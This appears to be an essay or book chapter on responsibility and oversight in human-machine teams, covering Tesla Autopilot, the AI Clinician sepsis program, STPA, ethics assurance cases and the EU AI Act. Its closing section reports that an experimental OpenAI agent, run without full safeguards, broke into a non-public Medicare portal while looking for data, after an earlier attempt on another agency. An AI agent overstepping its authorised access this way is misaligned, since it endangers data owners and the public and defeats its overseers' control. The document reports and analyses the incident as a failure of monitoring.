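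Tesla was also in a good position to intervene in the three months before the crash. During that time, the car had suspended Autopilot 23 times because McGee was not paying attention. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. On his last journey, the car had already suspended Autopilot once and was one warning away from doing so again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond to the report.

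Tesla's best defence is that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot. Drivers dropped phones before it existed, and others have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. That is a good reason to doubt how much Autopilot contributed to this crash, but it is a weaker defence of Tesla's conduct. After suspending McGee's use of Autopilot 23 times, Tesla had identified him as dangerous and could have made the next suspension continue after he parked.

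## How engineers and roboticists analyse these failures

Engineers try to find ethical failures in human-autonomy teams before they happen, by working out how a machine, the people around it and the organisation that runs it could cause harm together.

### From an incomplete specification to an uncompensated patient

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) trace one way a design problem can leave an injured person with nobody to sue. The group included engineers, a philosopher, a lawyer and a hospital doctor. They start from the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its explicit specification tells it to do. They attribute this gap to the complexity of the setting and the system, and to the transfer of decisions that used to rest on human judgement.

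One of their cases is AI Clinician, an experimental program that advises doctors on sepsis, a condition associated with at least one in 20 deaths in England. Doctors can raise a septic patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids or with drugs called vasopressors, and they disagree about the right balance. The program uses 48 variables to sort each patient into one of 750 states, then recommends one of five dose levels for each treatment. It uses only the patient's present state, not their history, and has access only to what staff have entered in the electronic record.

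The designers intended the program to help treat the patient well, but they specified that it should choose actions with a high predicted chance of moving the patient to a higher-scoring state. An action can meet that specification without being good treatment. For example, some of the fluid a patient loses is never recorded, so the program may recommend more fluid for someone who a doctor at the bedside could see already had too much. The program would still be following its specification, so this would not be a malfunction.

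Testing may not reveal the problem, because the surest way to test the advice is to follow it, which could harm patients. The developers instead used records of past treatment to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed the advice. To do this, they had to assume that doctors also based their decisions only on the patient's recorded state at that moment.

Suppose a doctor follows bad advice from the program and the patient dies. Like Matthias, Burton and colleagues hold that blame requires control and knowledge. The designers could not fully write down what they intended, partly because medical opinion on sepsis was unsettled. The doctor had the final say, so the responsibility gap is narrower than with a driverless car. But a busy doctor may stop questioning the program, and a doctor who works out every answer independently gets little benefit from it.

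The liability gap follows from how English law treats employees. If a doctor is negligent, the patient can claim against the doctor or the hospital that employs them. A doctor who reasonably relied on the program was not negligent. The program is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a civil wrong for which the hospital would have to pay, even if a human colleague would have been negligent in giving the same advice. The patient could claim against the manufacturer, but would have to prove that it was at fault or that the product was defective. Burton and colleagues doubt that the UK's product liability statute covers software delivered over the internet. The patient or the family may therefore bear the loss, and an employer has a financial reason to replace staff with a machine even where the machine is more dangerous.

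The inference from specification to responsibility is weaker than the inference from specification to liability. If the designers knew that the record left out some fluid losses, they could have warned doctors or excluded the patients most at risk, and they may deserve blame for doing neither, as with the other risks discussed with Matthias's argument.

Machine learning does not close the semantic gap. Engineers no longer have to write out every rule, but they must show that the system learned what they intended. Burton and colleagues describe a driving system that rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% likely in the next, although a person could not tell the frames apart.

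The usual remedy is to make the system do less, for example by restricting a car to mapped streets. But simplifying can also create a hazard, as when AI Clinician's designers made their task manageable by leaving out information that doctors use. Burton and colleagues propose that mixed teams of engineers, doctors and lawyers judge difficult cases during design, compare those judgements with their principles and with what is technically feasible, and revise each until they fit together. They adapt this method, called reflective equilibrium, from the philosopher John Rawls. The method would help a team notice what it had failed to specify, but Burton and colleagues call their wider proposals for safety assurance "largely aspirational".

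### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Many engineers assess safety by asking which parts of a system might break and how often. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, explain that this misses accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact in a way nobody planned. They draw on systems safety, a discipline that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to develop. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. It can be set out in five steps:

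1. Losses: list the outcomes that the people concerned are unwilling to accept.
2. Hazards: identify the states of the system that could lead to those losses.
3. Control structure: draw who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going down and feedback coming up.
4. Unsafe control actions: for each command, work out how giving it, withholding it, mistiming it, or stopping it too soon or too late could create a hazard.
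5. Causal scenarios: explain why a controller might act that way, including one who is competent and careful.

Suppose a hospital has 12 delivery robots and one remote supervisor, and each robot needs 2 minutes of help in every 20. The losses include a patient receiving an urgent medicine too late and a robot injuring someone. Losses need not be physical, so the hospital could also list a supervisor taking the blame for a delay that nobody in the job could have prevented.

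In the case of the late medicine, the hazard is a robot that has stopped while carrying an urgent medicine. No patient has been harmed yet, so someone can still intervene.

In the control structure, managers set the number of robots and the supervisor's rules, the supervisor takes over stuck robots, and each robot controls its own wheels. The robots send camera images and calls for help to the supervisor, who should report waiting times to the managers. Drawing this structure may reveal missing feedback. For example, a nurse waiting for a medicine may have no way to tell the supervisor that it is urgent.

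The analyst then examines the commands, including those that managers give:

| How the command goes wrong | Supervisor takes control of a stuck robot | Managers assign robots to a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Leaves an urgent medicine waiting by a lift | Assign nobody to cover the supervisor's break |
| Given when unsafe | Drives forward while a patient stands outside the camera's view | Assign more robots than one person can help |
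| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Frees three robots carrying linen first | Add a second supervisor after the busiest half hour |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Hands back control while the robot still blocks a doorway | Keep the old ratio after the robots start to need more help |

The supervisor might leave an urgent medicine waiting for several reasons. The screen may list calls by arrival time without showing what each robot carries. The supervisor may be steering another robot out of the way of a resuscitation team. The wireless network may have lost the call. Or the robots may need more help than one person can give. The hospital can check this last possibility with arithmetic before it buys the robots.

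Twelve robots that each need 2 minutes of help in every 20 create enough work for 12 × 2/20 = 1.2 supervisors. They would make 36 calls an hour if they kept to schedule, but one person can answer only 30, so calls pile up. The queue eventually stops growing because a stuck robot makes no further calls, but the robots spend more time standing still. Even a supervisor who never paused could help each robot only once every 24 minutes, so the average wait would be at least 4 minutes and the hospital would get at most five-sixths of its planned deliveries.

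With 8 robots, the workload is 0.8, which seems to leave a fifth of the supervisor's time free. If the robots called at even intervals, none would have to wait. But calls sometimes coincide, and if three robots call at once, the last waits 4 minutes. The table shows the average wait in a standard queueing model, where the time between calls and the length of each rescue vary randomly around their averages:

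| Robots | Supervisors | Workload per supervisor | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 minutes |
| 12 | 1 | 1.2 | 6.2 minutes |
| 12 | 2, sharing all calls | 0.6 | 0.6 minutes |

In this model, about 64% of calls from the 8 robots arrive while the supervisor is busy. The real figure could be higher if calls cluster at the change of shift. Telling the supervisor to pay more attention would not change these numbers. The hospital needs fewer robots per supervisor, or robots that need less help. It could also have the supervisor answer urgent calls first, but other deliveries would then wait longer.

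STPA gives the analyst a reason to calculate the waiting times and identifies the managers' staffing decision as an unsafe control action. It does not produce the waiting times itself or determine how long a wait is acceptable. If the analyst includes no one above the supervisor in the control structure, the analysis will find the supervisor's mistakes and miss the managers', which makes it easier to turn the supervisor into a moral crumple zone.

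### Ethical hazards, transparency levels and assurance cases

Safety engineers already look for dangers such as medicine being given late. Roboticists have developed additional tools for harms that a safety analysis might miss.

BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution first published in 2016, is a guide to the ethical design and use of robots. It defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard as a potential source of such harm. A design team identifies the hazards, assesses the risk from each, chooses a way to reduce it and checks whether that works. The guide lists hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and people treating a robot as human.

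The hospital might use the guide to examine the robot's warm voice, which could lead nurses to stop checking the medicines. The team could change what the voice says and then test whether nurses still check. An ordinary safety analysis might never consider the voice, because a voice cannot physically injure anyone. However, the hospital cannot use the guide to decide how much deception is too much, or how to weigh a lonely patient's pleasure in the robot's company against the risk that she misunderstands what it is. Multiplying probability by severity would only hide that judgement, because someone would still have to make it when choosing the severity score.

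IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, deals with transparency. It recognises that people need different information and sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

- Level 0: no transparency.
- Level 1: information about how the system works, with examples.
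- Level 2: interactive training material.
- Level 3: an explanation, on request, of what the system has just done.
- Level 4: an answer to what it would do in a given situation.
- Level 5: continuous explanation that adapts to the user.

With these levels, a hospital can write a testable requirement into a contract instead of asking for a "transparent" robot. But someone still has to decide which level each group needs. A supervisor with 12 robots may have no time for continuous explanation, and a fluent explanation can make people accept wrong advice. Even a high level of transparency does not establish that oversight works. Longo warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which operators receive confidence scores and reasons but have no real ability to check or correct the system's classification.

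An assurance case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system will be acceptable in a particular setting. The engineer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence and explicit assumptions, so that a critic can see which part is weak. Engineers have long used these arguments for safety. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, the public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt them formally.

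Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, extend this approach from safety to ethics. Their template has four main principles:

- Beneficence: using the system should benefit the people it affects.
- Non-maleficence: it should not cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: they should remain able to live and act according to their own reasons.
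- Justice: the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy should fall equitably among them.

Transparency supports all four and applies to both the argument and the machine. They define a system as ethically acceptable if no one it affects could reasonably object to its use in that setting.

The principle of justice covers cases like the colonoscopy outages, where a change improves the average outcome but leaves some patients worse off. If the robots speed up deliveries overall but keep getting stuck in the hospital's old wing, patients there could reasonably object. The hospital would then have to respond, for example by keeping porters in that wing.

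Somebody must still decide who counts as affected and which objections are reasonable. Porter and colleagues say people should not work through the template mechanically, and they want those directly affected to help build and check each case. The standard is demanding, and the University of York suggests it could serve as a "gold standard". A deployer who follows it may have to reject a machine that does more good than harm if the people it harms get too little in return.

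The strength of an assurance case also depends on how well its evidence matches the setting in which the system will be used. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8 was acceptable because it had performed well on a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A good assurance case states the setting explicitly, so a reviewer can ask whether evidence from another aircraft applies.

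Porter and colleagues illustrate their template with an imaginary robo-taxi service. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues work with staff of the company Ufonia to apply it to AI voice agents in healthcare. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, the template has since become part of the BIG Argument, a broader method for AI safety cases. Engineers are therefore using and extending the template, but this does not show that patients are better off.

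### Three analyses from 2026

Three works published in 2026 take a broader view than an analysis of one machine, and all conclude that separate fixes will not be enough. They support that conclusion with different methods:

| | Method | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Sort research from five broad fields into a common list of risks | Studies of individual risks | Few tests of how one risk leads to another |
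| Kroll and colleagues | Draw lessons for AI from past disasters | Investigations and histories of accidents | No systematic comparison with similar organisations that avoided disaster |
| Longo | Reviews selected literature on drone swarms and works through two examples | Technical studies, ethics and social theory | The examples show how harm could spread, not how often it does |

Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, divide work with AI into four stages: allocating tasks, interacting, giving feedback, and adopting the system over time. They group the risks into misplaced trust, mental overload, unclear accountability, loss of ability, conflicting goals, and anxiety about AI. Their main contribution is a model of how one risk can cause another. For example, an overloaded person takes mental shortcuts and trusts the system too much, then loses skill after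 relying on it for a long time.

A deployer could use this model to look for side effects. A hospital that adds detailed explanations to prevent misplaced trust, for instance, may overload its doctors, who then accept advice without reading the explanations. However, Ahmed and colleagues describe the strength and direction of the proposed links as "largely untested", and the evidence on some of them is mixed. For example, pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study did not abandon correct answers more often under time pressure, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on loss of skill.

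Ahmed and colleagues also include a table that matches existing remedies to 22 specific problems, such as alert fatigue. Each problem falls under just one of the six groups, which they see as evidence that current remedies are too isolated. They may be right, but the table cannot establish this, because each row starts from one narrow problem and a remedy could have effects that the table does not show.

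*Unsafe at any AUC* takes its title from Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety and from a common measure of how well a model performs. Kroll and colleagues identify six lessons that they think AI developers have failed to learn:

- Organisations underestimate risk.
- Incentives reward growth or speed over safety.
- Constant rushing uses up safety margins.
- Employees hide bad news.
- Safe components can form an unsafe system.
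- Organisations push difficult decisions, and the blame for them, onto operators and users.

Unlike a purely theoretical model, real accidents show that these conditions can contribute to disaster. But a study of disasters alone cannot show how much each condition raises the risk, because many companies rush work and discourage bad news without a fatal accident. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without those habits, including ones that had no accident.

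Short accounts of complex events can also mislead. Kroll and colleagues present the operator in the Tempe crash as a moral crumple zone and attribute her failure to the known problems of monitoring automation, but they leave out that she was streaming a television programme. Uber's design and staffing still mattered, but her choice affects how far a designer could expect to prevent the crash.

Longo examines teams of people and drone swarms at three levels: the operator's interface, the organisation, and public and legal ideas about what a crisis is. One of his examples is a swarm that helps rescuers decide whom to treat first. In one study he cites, software that estimated heart rate from drone footage was off by 14.3 beats per minute overall and failed in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected its performance.

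If the interface reduces this information to one confidence score, the operator sees a recommendation to approve but not the reasons to doubt it. The organisation's log then records the approval but not what the operator could have known. Over time, rescuers and the public may come to assume that the people a swarm can detect are the people who need help, and overlook those under rubble. Improving the display would still leave the log incomplete, and even a complete log would not identify the people the swarm had missed.

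In Longo's other example, an organisation measures operators' heart rate or brain activity so that the swarm can take over when they are overloaded. This is meant to support operators, but it could also harm them. The same data could later influence promotions or decisions about who is fit to work. Operators may be unable to refuse the monitoring because of their place in the hierarchy, and a model trained on other people may misread those who are neurodivergent.

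The technical problems in the rescue example have been measured, but the wider chain of effects is a reasoned possibility. Longo presents his design recommendations as "working hypotheses". Even so, his analysis is more useful to a deployer than a general call for ethical design, because it ties questions to particular decisions, such as whether the display marks a predicted casualty location as predicted. He also works on the ethics of a project developing such swarms, so engineers can answer the questions before the design is fixed.

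The agreement among the three works is weaker support than it may appear, because they draw on overlapping ideas. Longo relies on Elish's account of moral crumple zones, as do Kroll and colleagues. Also, none of the three works tests a package of coordinated measures against the separate fixes they criticise.

### Whether these methods prevent harm

A method can improve an analysis without preventing harm. To prevent harm in the case of the hospital's robots, the analysis has to identify the overload, managers have to change the staffing, and the change has to shorten the wait for medicines. The calculation above makes the overload easy to identify, and the hospital could measure whether the wait gets shorter, but changing the staffing depends on money and authority.

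Organisations have often identified a danger and then failed to act on it. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, an internal stress test had shown that rising interest rates threatened its bonds. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank's risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Before the Tempe crash, Uber likewise had recordings of operators using their phones. More thorough hazard analysis would have helped little in either case unless it had also changed who could insist on a response.

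Better evidence of prevention comes from safety programmes that control what an organisation may do. Kroll and colleagues cite SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme to ensure the quality of work on submarine hulls. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under it. Kroll and colleagues count the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, as covered by the programme, but the Navy had not certified that submarine. They report that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return it to service sooner. The programme's record is encouraging, though submarines, crews and equipment also changed over the same decades. It supports a programme with power over maintenance, which goes well beyond listing hazards in a document.

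Kroll and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether keeping records about an AI system reduces risk, and they warn that paperwork can become a ritual that makes an organisation look careful. Appointing a critic may also achieve little. In experiments they cite, people assigned to argue the opposing side had limited effect when they did not actually hold that view.

So far, the evidence supports these methods mainly as ways to organise analysis. The queueing example shows that a structured analysis can expose a serious problem, but it does not show that hospitals using STPA have fewer injuries than others. Similarly, a completed ethics assurance case does not show that people were treated more fairly.

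A trial could help show whether STPA and an ethics assurance case work better than a hospital's usual safety review. If 20 hospitals planned to introduce similar robots, researchers could randomly assign half to use these methods and half to use their usual review, with the same amount of staff time. They would record which hazards each team found, which recommendations managers adopted, how long urgent medicines waited, and whether delays were concentrated on particular wards. They could compare delays and near misses, but serious injuries would probably be too rare. Recording which recommendations managers adopted would distinguish a poor analysis from a good one that managers ignored.

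Deployers can deal with inaction without waiting for such a trial. Kroll and colleagues describe how software companies use an "error budget", an agreed limit on failures of a service. Once a team exceeds the limit, it delays new features, and leaders who override the rule have to account for it. A hospital could commit to withdrawing four of its 12 robots if urgent medicines wait more than two minutes on average in any week. Software companies have a commercial reason to keep such promises because downtime loses them customers. A late medicine harms the patient far more than the hospital, so an outside body may have to enforce the hospital's limit.

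## What designers and deployers owe

A hospital that works out that one supervisor cannot look after twelve robots has learned something about queues. Whether it must then hire a second supervisor is a moral question. The argument that it must has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who controls the conditions in which other people have to work, and can foresee that those conditions will defeat them, owes reasonable precautions to those workers and to third parties who could get hurt.
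2. Designers and deployers often have that control and foresight.
3. Therefore, designers and deployers often owe those precautions.

The first premise applies to ordinary work as well as to machines. If a haulage firm sets a schedule that its drivers can keep only by driving through the night, and one of them falls asleep and hits a family's car, the firm has wronged both the driver and the family. The driver may share the blame, but he could only have refused the job, whereas the firm could easily have changed the schedule. Control and foresight both matter, because a weather forecaster may foresee that fog will cause crashes but has no control over anyone's schedule, and a firm with a sensible schedule cannot foresee that a bridge will collapse.

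A good deal of evidence supports the second premise. Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people oversee reliable machines badly, and Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones before the crash in Tempe. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, add that automation moves decisions from the moment of danger to the design stage. People seldom condemn a driver who makes the wrong choice in a split second. An engineer who programs the same choice has months to think, so the public may reasonably expect a better one.

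The firm that controls how a system is used may not be the one that can foresee its failures. A small clinic that buys diagnostic software sets its own staff rota but may not know where the software fails. The vendor knows where it fails but has no say over the rota. If lacking control or knowledge were an excuse, neither firm would owe anything. So the vendor has to tell the clinic what it knows, and the clinic has to ask and can't plead ignorance if it never did.

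### Reasonable precautions and the transfer of risk

British safety law requires risks to be made "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Since a 1949 judgment about a miner killed by a rockfall, British courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. This is stricter than weighing costs and benefits evenly. An employer who did that would reject a £12,000 precaution that prevents harm valued at £10,000, but under ALARP the employer would probably still have to pay for it.

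Menon and Alexander point out a weakness in the way engineers usually apply ALARP. Most safety guidance outside the nuclear industry requires a low total risk but gives little advice on balancing one risk against another. A machine can reduce the total risk while moving some of the danger from one group of people to another. Menon and Alexander argue that the designer must justify such a transfer explicitly, even if the total risk falls.

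One of their examples is a car that has fewer collisions than human drivers but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 100 pedestrians a year, and that two firms offer to replace them:

| | Children injured | Others injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Car A | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Car B | 30 | 30 | 60 |

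Both cars reduce injuries by 40%, so the totals give no reason to prefer either. Car A makes everyone safer, though children gain less than other people, while car B raises injuries to children by half. Menon and Alexander want a justification in both cases, because they count it as a transfer of risk when a group bears a larger share of the risk that remains. That seems right, but the maker of car A has to explain why it could not do more for children, while the maker of car B has to explain to parents why their children should be in more danger so that others can be in less. It is hard to see what the maker of car B could say if a different setting would avoid this with little loss.

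Menon and Alexander describe several ways to distribute improvements. "Fairness in improvement" means reducing every risk by a similar amount, and "fairness in outcome" means working on the largest risks first. A hospital whose delivery robots keep getting stuck in its old wing could shorten the wait slightly on every ward, or spend the whole budget on the old wing. Patients in the old wing have the stronger claim if their medicines arrive dangerously late, but the choice matters much less if no ward's wait is long enough to harm anyone.

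A deployer can also transfer risk to others through its staffing. When Uber removed the second person from its test cars, it increased the danger to people crossing the road, who gained nothing from the saving.

### Four objections

Employers sometimes cite the operator's consent, which can justify some risks to the operator. A test pilot who knows an aircraft's faults, and could turn down the flight without losing her job, may accept a danger to herself that her employer could not impose on a passenger. But she cannot accept it on behalf of people on the ground. Menon and Alexander note that civilians may not know that an army is using autonomous systems near them, and that patients and road users may not know what principles a machine acts on. Consent also does not make an operator able to do the task, and someone who sincerely agrees to watch an empty road for eight hours may still be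 unable to do it.

The second objection is that the operator received a warning. A warning gives the operator some of the firm's foresight but none of its control. It works when the reader can act on it, as a hospital can when a designer tells it never to use a robot near an open stairwell. People can't follow a warning to "stay alert at all times." Engineers who follow ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, first try to remove a hazard by design, then guard against it, and use warnings only for whatever danger is left. A firm's warning also shows that it foresaw the danger, which supports the second premise. Tesla had warned its drivers extensively, and the jury in Benavides still found the company partly responsible.

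The objection about delay is harder to answer. If a machine would save lives, every month of testing costs some of them. Suppose that a machine would save 40 lives a year, and that three months of trials would reveal a fault whose repair saves 5 more. Waiting costs 10 lives, once. Over ten years from today, the firm has three options:

| Policy | Lives saved in ten years |
|---|---|
| Deploy now and never repair the fault | 400 |
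| Test for three months, then deploy with the repair | about 439 |
| Deploy now and repair the fault after three months | about 449 |

The last policy does best, and people who favour speed usually have it in mind. It depends on the firm finding the fault while customers are using the machine, and then paying to repair a product that already sells. The calculation also assumes that the machine saves 40 lives a year, but the trial was often meant to test whether it does.

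Menon and Alexander allow for this argument under the name "long-term risk benefit". Designers may accept more risk at first if they can demonstrate that fewer people will die over the long term, but they must justify this explicitly and should use the argument only to adjust a plan that rests on other grounds. Menon and Alexander also distinguish medicine from transport. A diagnostic machine in a remote region may serve patients who have no doctor and get no care while they wait for it, whereas people waiting for a driverless car already have drivers. The argument is therefore strongest where people would otherwise go without. Even there, it justifies leaving out only the precautions that cause delay. A camera that detects a distracted driver, or a second supervisor at the change of shift, need not delay deployment for long.

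Finally, a firm that causes harm isn't excused because a competitor would have deployed the same machine anyway, even if its own restraint would have saved nobody. Firms can usually deploy carefully and stay in the market, since a robot with a proper stop button still sells. Menon and Alexander accept that the competitive pressure is real. They warn that the race to release the first product of its kind encourages "quick and dirty" development, and that firms may keep known problems to themselves for commercial reasons. A firm that cuts corners only because its rivals do has good reason to want a rule that binds them all, and it can show that it is sincere by publishing its own failures.

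### Who owes what

The argument also suggests how to divide the duties, since each party owes the precautions that depend on what it controls and knows:

| Duty | Designer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | Publish where the machine fails and how often | Pass this on to staff and to the people affected |
| Usable interface | Show operators what they need in time to act | Check that this works on the real site |
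| Limits on use | Build in the limits that software can enforce | Keep the machine out of places and tasks nobody has tested |
| Trials | Test with ordinary operators, including tired ones | Repeat the trial on site before full use |
| Staffing | State how much help each machine needs | Provide enough people to give it |
| Training | Supply material and a practice mode | Give staff paid time to use them |
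| Power to stop | Build a control that leaves the machine in a safe state | Let staff use it without penalty |
| Incident reporting | Look for patterns across customers and warn them all | Tell the designer, the authorities and those affected |
| Compensation | Pay for harm caused by the product | Pay for harm caused by how it used the product |

A vendor can be dishonest even when it quotes an accurate figure. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives an example from software for diagnosing multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Doctors diagnose the disease partly by the share of plasma cells in a marrow sample, and the usual criteria require at least 10%. If a sample has exactly 10%, a program that labels every cell as something other than a plasma cell correctly labels 90% of the cells but misses the cancer. A vendor could truthfully advertise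 this program as 90% accurate, but it owes the hospital the share of plasma cells that the program finds, and separate figures for unusual types of cell, where it may do worse.

The interface can mislead in a similar way. Gitau describes a cell that a program rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be another type. If the screen shows only "plasma cell", the doctor does not learn that the program was close to guessing. The designer could have the program refer such cells to an expert instead of classifying them. Only the designer can build this limit on use, and the deployer then has to make sure that an expert has time to review the cells.

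People's ability to stop a machine depends on management as much as on engineering. A nurse who stops a delivery robot because it seems about to hit a patient will sometimes be wrong. If her manager then asks why the ward missed its delivery target, she will hesitate next time, which makes the stop button less useful. Deployers who provide a stop button therefore have to accept some unnecessary stops.

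Compensation needs a rule about who pays first. An injured patient often cannot tell whether the product or the staffing was at fault, and the designer and deployer each have an interest in blaming the other. It is probably fairest for the deployer to pay promptly and recover the designer's share afterwards, since the two firms have the records and lawyers to settle how much each owes. This rule would also help patients who fall into the liability gap that Burton and colleagues describe.

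Designers and deployers cannot pass most of these duties to the supervisor, because people cannot owe what they have no means of doing. She cannot add a second supervisor, redesign the alert, run the trial, correct the brochure or decide where the company sells its robots. A contract that makes her responsible for "safe operation" does not change this. She can take on some tasks, such as writing down each failure, but the deployer must still make sure somebody reads what she writes. She owes what is within her power: learning what the training teaches, staying off her phone, using the stop control when she sees danger, and saying so when she can no longer keep up. The deployer can hold her to that last duty only if it is prepared to act on what she says.

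### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes part of this division legally binding for "high-risk" systems. The Act's "provider", which develops a system and markets it under its own name, is roughly the designer. Its "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

Article 14 is mainly about providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, building in some of the safeguards and identifying others for the deployer to carry out. In proportion to the risk, the people who oversee it must be able to:

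- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

A further rule covers systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

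Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think that the system poses a risk, even when used as instructed, must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system in the workplace.

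These articles plainly cover information, competence and authority, three of the five conditions of oversight. Neither mentions the time an overseer needs, and they address sustained attention only indirectly, through the item on automation bias. A court could read "necessary support" to include enough colleagues and enough time for each case. Until one does, a deployer could give a well-trained and fully authorised person far too many cases and still appear to comply. The articles also do not establish who is responsible for a harm. Gitau asks whether it should be the clinician who accepted a bad recommendation, the developer of an overconfident program or the institution that introduced it without safeguards, and finds no answer in the Act.

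Neither article's duties apply yet. The EU planned to apply them from August 2026 to systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring staff or sorting emergency patients, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act exempts military systems and leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety legislation. So even in Europe, these articles would not have applied to the Patriot batteries, or directly to Uber's test car.

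### Whether awareness of automation bias is enough

An overseer who knows all about automation bias can still miss the machine's errors, because knowing that people trust machines too readily does not help her identify which answers are wrong. A general warning could easily lead her to override answers at random, which did more harm than good in the earlier example of a decision aid. The people who checked greenhouse gas figures did not understand the reporting rules, and awareness of automation bias would not have taught them those rules.

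Gitau writes that automation bias is most dangerous when the person is short of time, the task is demanding, and the machine seems authoritative. All three are normal for doctors who examine bone marrow. Awareness of the bias might make the machine seem less authoritative, but the time pressure and the demands of the task depend on the hospital. He therefore wants interfaces that show how confident the program is and make it easy to disagree, audits that look for patterns of error, and hospitals that maintain their doctors' own ability to read samples.

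Gitau also wants doctors to confirm each recommendation before it enters the patient's record. This is less convincing, because a doctor in a hurry can confirm a recommendation without looking, and the record will then look as if she had checked it. Asking the doctor for her own answer before she sees the program's would be a better use of the same few seconds, at least where she is good at the task. Gitau argues from one specialty and does not test his proposals, so a hospital would still need to measure whether they work.

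Article 14 of the Act begins by requiring that people can oversee the system effectively, and awareness is only one item on its list. A provider that only added a paragraph about automation bias to its manual would arguably fail the requirement for effective oversight. The danger is that awareness is the easiest item to document. An inspector can check a certificate from an hour's training in a minute, but has to ask for a trial to learn whether overseers catch more errors after the training.

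### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had both designed and deployed the agent, with no operator between the company and the people affected. The case therefore largely isolates the duties to monitor a machine and report what it does.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of how an experimental model got into the non-public part of a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI was training and evaluating the model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, and did not intend to release it. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It had difficulty finding the figures, and got into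 the non-public part of the portal while looking for them. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what followed from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
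| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
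| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 101 |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies at a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

Whether OpenAI was careless in June is open to argument. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report of the Australian coverage, cites a Reuters assessment that the incident may be the first known case of an AI agent breaking into a government website, so OpenAI could say that it did not expect the break-in. But it had chosen to run the model without its full safeguards, on tasks that led it to look for government data. According to Information Age, the agent had just tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. A person watching live or an automatic alarm might have stopped it then. OpenAI later added network restrictions and more monitoring, so these precautions were probably available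 before, though their cost is not public.

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the incident, which was a failure of monitoring. It found the incident only because its agents' attack on the technology company Hugging Face in July led it to review earlier activity.

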